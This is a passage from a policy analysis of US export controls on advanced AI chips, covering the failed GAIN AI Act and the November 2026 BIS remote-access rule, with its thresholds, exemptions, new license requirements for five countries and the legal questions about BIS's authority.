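An early version would have put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones, including those in allied countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). By December, a narrower version would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

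Neither version limited where a buyer could install its chips or train its models. The early one might still have affected foreign sites, because a company like G42 would have had to wait behind American customers. Microsoft, as an American buyer, could presumably have claimed priority even for chips it meant to send to Abu Dhabi. The later version would not have affected sales to the UAE, which is not under an arms embargo.

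Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act disagreed mainly about whether chips were scarce. If factories are already making as many as they can, each chip sold to China is one that an American company can't have. Nvidia said its sales abroad did not deprive US customers of chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the bill would speed up China's own AI efforts and keep American chipmakers from getting a fair price. According to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025), Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of chips, supported the bill, while Nvidia, which sells them, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, opposed it.

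The White House also opposed the bill. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it because the administration wanted American chips to spread around the world. The House version of the defense bill did not include the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act then turned to the SAFE Act, which would tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, dealt with renting chips over a network, which BIS took up in its November 2026 rule.

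## The November 2026 remote-access rule and what it lets US firms do

The Gulf licenses and agreements settled who could receive chips, and in November 2026 BIS extended its controls to who could use them after delivery. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" requires a license when a data center abroad gives companies from China or another embargoed country more than a small amount of computing power. Under the diffusion rule, a US company with universal status had to calculate how much of its fleet was abroad. It can now put any share of its fleet abroad, but it has to know who its customers are and who owns them.

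### How renting became a controlled use

BIS's old advice was that renting out computing power fell outside export controls because the chips stay in the provider's data center. In the wording WilmerHale quotes, the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

The October 2023 rule made the law less clear, because it covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" based in an embargoed country. In the provision, BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with operations elsewhere, but didn't mention a Malaysian data center that rented its chips to Chinese customers.

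BIS never enforced the diffusion rule's controls on renting chips for training, and its policy statement of May 13, 2025 covered only models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement also applied to chips that a cloud provider already had, because US export rules count a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a transfer.

The statement did not cover a Chinese company that rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia to train an ordinary chatbot. Purpose is also hard to prove for a general model, because the same model can write advertisements and summarize intercepted messages.

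Some members of Congress wanted a control that didn't depend on purpose. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud," according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill and BIS supported it, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

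BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the bill.

### The test in section 744.24

The remote-access rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a license when four conditions are met:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States.
2. The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP.
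3. It provides that access to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country.
4. The person sending the chips knows this, or is aware that it is highly probable.

The data center itself can be in any foreign country, including Norway or Japan. The new control is aimed at data centers outside arms-embargoed nations, since BIS already presumed denial for those inside them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) instead summarized the rule as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed nations.

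The threshold is low for current hardware. National Law Review calculated that four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, exceed it. The limit appears to apply to how much computing power a customer can use at once, not to hours of use. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s all year without triggering it, but not 800 for a week.

A developer could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 under the threshold, but frontier training would be impractical. If 760 H100s worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips, they would need about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than four years at peak speed.

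A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centers. This would work well for running finished models, which don't need all the chips in one place, but poorly for training a large one. If the sites were networked closely enough to train one model together, they would probably be "linked data centers," and BIS would count their capacity together.

BIS defines linked data centers as sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies connect their sites in much this way, so on a broad reading, all of Microsoft's foreign data centers could form one linked group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that BIS did not make clear whether a provider must add together the access it gives to separate restricted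 customers.

Together, the two ambiguities mean the limit could be 12 million TPP for each Chinese company at each site, or 12 million for all Chinese companies across a provider's whole foreign network. The difference may not matter for a small operator in Johor, but the second reading could bring most of Amazon's foreign data centers under a license requirement because Chinese customers use a few hundred chips in each of several countries.

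As law firms describe section 744.24, the license requirement covers advanced chips going to the data center even if the Chinese customers won't use them. If a US company with 100,000 H100s in Norway rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company and then orders another 20,000 for its own research, that order apparently needs a license too. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest.

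### Chinese customers in American data centers

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from a data center in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed in Texas have not been exported, and that a "transfer (in-country)" under the regulations happens only within a foreign country. A US cloud company near the limit in Norway could therefore move its Chinese customers to Virginia.

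This gap is large if the aim is to keep American computing power away from Chinese AI developers, but smaller if the aim is to watch what they do, because US authorities can more easily demand records and stop the service in the United States. BIS said the rule was meant to keep companies from getting around existing controls through data centers in third countries, which fits the narrower scope.

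BIS has also removed its control on model weights, so a Chinese company that trained a large model in Virginia would no longer need a license under that control to send the weights to Shanghai. Other restrictions, such as those on military users, would still apply.

### Indirect users and customer checks

The phrase "to or for" extends the control beyond the company that signs the rental contract. In the preamble, BIS describes cases in which the data center's direct customer isn't from an embargoed country but is training, helping to train, or merely providing a model for a company that is.

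The last case could affect US labs that have no customers in China. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but its controlling owner, Geely, is based in China, so Volvo would probably count as a Chinese company under this test. Suppose a US lab rents 50,000 chips in Norway to run its models and sells Volvo's engineers access to them. The engineers share those chips with many other users and might use the equivalent of only a few chips themselves.

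Volvo is far below 12 million TPP if "access" means the capacity a customer uses or reserves, which is much the more plausible reading. Counting all the capacity behind the service would put Volvo far above that figure, along with every other Chinese-owned company that uses a commercial chatbot. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assumes something close to the first reading when it advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each group of customers.

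BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether people or companies from embargoed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. Holland & Knight reads the standard as covering not just ownership but control, which is harder to check because it can rest on contracts or board seats that don't appear in a shareholder register.

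Several other provisions close off ways around the test:

- **Later changes in use.** If a data center buys chips for a European customer and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the change itself needs a license. This applies to whoever has the chips, even if that company took no part in importing them.
- **Foreign-made servers.** US export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts. Companies can't rely on that exemption if they know that the chips inside a server will end up in a prohibited use.
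- **Notice to buyers.** A supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need one.
- **Individual notices.** BIS can inform a particular company that it needs a license for specified items, persons or destinations.

American companies' data centers are not exempt. A US lab with its own data center in Norway has to check its tenants just as a Norwegian operator would.

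### The older 50 percent test

The new threshold applies alongside the October 2023 control, which BIS now reads as covering a data center if a company from an embargoed country remotely uses more than half of its computing power. BIS says the control also applies if such a company bought the chips.

A site can meet one test without meeting the other. A data center with 500 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese company provides that company with only 4.7 million TPP, well under the new threshold, but the company uses 60 percent of the site. At the 100,000-chip site in Norway, a Chinese tenant with 1,000 chips uses 1 percent of the capacity but has 15.8 million TPP.

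The difference may also affect an applicant's chances of approval. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. According to Katten, direct sales to companies from embargoed countries still face a presumption of denial, with a limited exception for weaker chips going to China or Macau. An operator whose main customer is Chinese would presumably face that stricter policy too.

Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that earlier in November Nvidia had told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That would keep an operator below the 50 percent test, if business means computing power. But an operator with 10,000 H100s could follow Nvidia's instruction and still rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times the new threshold.

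### Recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system," a tool that companies use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made.

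The exemption applies only if the chips are used exclusively for permitted purposes. If a Chinese video company rented 5,000 H100s in Thailand to choose what its users see next, and used the same chips at night to train a system that generates video, the whole arrangement would lose the exemption. A system that both recommends products and writes descriptions of them wouldn't qualify either, since BIS excluded anything that generates new content.

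The exemption for operators serving recommender systems may not be permanent. Katten points out that under the preamble they may continue for 90 days and then need a license, while the regulation itself exempts them. The regulation should prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Ninety days for existing customers

A data center that was already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from embargoed countries must obtain a license within 90 days of the rule's effective date or stop providing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027 and stresses that the operator must have received the license by then, not just applied for it.

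That is a short period for a case-by-case review that may involve several departments. A Malaysian operator that applied in mid-December would have about two months before the deadline, while the government's timetable allows 90 days for a disputed application.

BIS also changed course in less than six months. Its guidance of May 31, 2026 told genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the export rules that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). The November rule gave operators with large Chinese customers a deadline to get permission or end the service.

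BIS wrote that an operator that misses the date would "face future export restrictions," but it did not declare the continued service illegal. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. If nobody ships a chip or changes its use, it is hard to find an export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS would most likely penalize the operator by blocking its next order of chips, which would hurt a growing company much more than one whose data center is already full.

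### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies whatever the data center does with the chips and whoever its customers are. BIS judged that these five countries presented a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it can add other countries.

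Officials review applications case by case. They consider national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on what its government does. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

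A supplier needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the supplier must report each shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and its TPP.

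Under the diffusion rule, a US cloud company with universal status and a million H100-equivalents could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Now it can put any number there, while its Malaysian competitors, who could buy freely from May 2025 until November 2026, need permission for every order. Oracle's plans for Malaysia were well over the old 7 percent limit, and it can carry them out without a license.

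BIS will learn from the monthly reports how much computing power each American company adds in the five countries, but not what share of the company's fleet that is. The old twice-yearly reports also covered chips in the United States and the other approved countries, because BIS needed the company's total to check the percentages.

The exemption is less certain for a US lab that rents its chips. If a Malaysian company owns and runs a data center and OpenAI is its only customer, the consignee is Malaysian, so the exemption depends on whether OpenAI is the end user. BIS called a company that rents most of a data center's computing power a "remote end user" when it explained the 50 percent test. A supplier could argue that an American tenant should also count as the end user, but BIS used the term to widen a restriction and may not accept it as grounds for widening an exemption.

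### Why accounts of the UAE differ

Holland & Knight lists the UAE as a sixth destination with a license requirement, except for transactions that involve only approved companies. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster, Katten and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer list five countries, without the UAE.

The UAE's move out of group D:4, which BIS's *News and Updates* announced in July 2026, probably explains this. BIS gave the UAE its own entry to keep the license requirement for buyers not on its approved list. The November rule restored the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which no longer included the UAE, so BIS still needed the entry to keep that requirement.

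Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that shipments to the five countries need licenses "for the first time," but shipments to the UAE already needed them. The firms seem to agree on the law but differ on what counts as new. Shipments need a license unless they go to an approved company in the UAE and involve only approved companies.

The exception lets any US company receive chips in Malaysia without a license, but in the UAE the company must be on BIS's list.

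### One lab, four countries

The law firms' summaries of the remote-access rule include no minimum share of computing power that a US company must keep in the United States, no maximum share for any one country, and no replacement for the old ban on training the largest models outside the approved countries. BIS could still set a quantity or restrict training in an individual license, but only where the company needs one.

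The table's example is a US lab that owns a million H100-equivalents and wants to train its largest model, using more than 10^26 operations, on 100,000 of them at its own site abroad. In the first four rows, the site serves no customers from embargoed countries. In the last row, the lab also rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company.

| Site | Diffusion rule, as written | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
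| Norway | Chips after one certification. Training allowed. | No license for the chips. No limit on training. |
| Switzerland | Too large for the 7 percent limit, but possible with national status from late 2025. Training only with BIS's permission. | No license for the chips. No limit on training. |
| Malaysia | Same as Switzerland. | No license for a US company, but the supplier reports monthly. No limit on training. |
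| UAE | Same as Switzerland. | No license if the lab and any other end users are on BIS's list. Otherwise a license, which could carry conditions. |
| Any of the four, with the Chinese tenant | The tenant could run models or train smaller ones, but not train a controlled model without BIS's permission. | License needed to start the rental and, apparently, for any further chips sent to the site. |

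The change for a US lab is clearest in Switzerland, which has no particular record of smuggling but faced the same limits as Malaysia and the UAE under the diffusion rule. The lab can now train there on the same terms as in Norway, regardless of how much computing capacity it has in Texas.

The last row changes in the other direction. In 2025 BIS cared about the size of the model the Chinese company was training. A tenant with 1,000 H100s would have needed more than three years at peak speed to reach 10^26 operations, so it posed no practical problem under that test. The remote-access rule limits the tenant's computing power even if the tenant only wants to run a chatbot for its own staff.

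A US lab can avoid the problem by not taking such tenants. A company that builds a campus to train its own models would lose little by doing this, but a cloud company with a general business in Asia would lose much more, because its customers include Chinese manufacturers, banks and game studios.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS described section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls," according to The Vanguard USA. But WilmerHale says the rule appears to claim broader authority for BIS, since it regulates a service that foreign companies provide as well as chip exports. The firm finds it notable that BIS claimed this power after supporting a bill to grant it.

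BIS can reasonably answer that it is controlling the chip, with rental as one of the uses, and that it has long required licenses that depend on how someone will use an item. The definition of a transfer as a change in end use or end user also supports this position. An agency that already has authority may still ask Congress to make it explicit, because a clear statute is easier to defend than an interpretation of an older one.

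The case for BIS's authority is strongest for new shipments. If BIS can block shipments to a data center that works for China's military, it can probably block shipments to one that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese AI company. The case is weaker for chips that companies exported lawfully years ago and still use in the same way, the situation the 90-day deadline covers. The claim that the 2023 control always covered renting is weaker still, given BIS's earlier advice and the example it chose when it wrote that provision.

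A court might not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so a challenger would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A 2024 Supreme Court decision would help the challenger, because it ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But a cloud company depends on BIS for future chips and has little reason to be the first to sue. An operator facing a penalty for past rentals would have more to gain from a challenge.

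The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but BIS issued it under its own authority, so who wrote it probably doesn't affect whether companies have to obey. It could matter when companies ask what "significant" or "linked" means, because the officials who answer such questions and review the licenses didn't draft those terms. Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, but any change may need the agreement of the Treasury and the Council.

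### First reactions

Law firms published advice within days and disagreed about how bad the rule was for clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called it the most significant expansion of advanced-computing export controls so far under the Trump administration. Katten saw some good news for data centers in allied countries, since a site in Europe could still buy American chips for ordinary customers. It also told lenders to check whether borrowers' customers were Chinese-owned, because a data center that lost its chip supply might be unable to repay its loans.

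The politics around the rule favored strict enforcement. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight, and Holland & Knight advised companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

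According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, the list of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. That gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to police their data centers even where no American company is involved.

The most important reaction for US companies may have come from the White House. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that President Trump had recently commented on possible restrictions on data centers that US companies operate abroad, but said it was unclear how his comments would translate into policy. Such restrictions would again limit where American companies could put their own chips, days after BIS had repealed the only rule that had ever done so.
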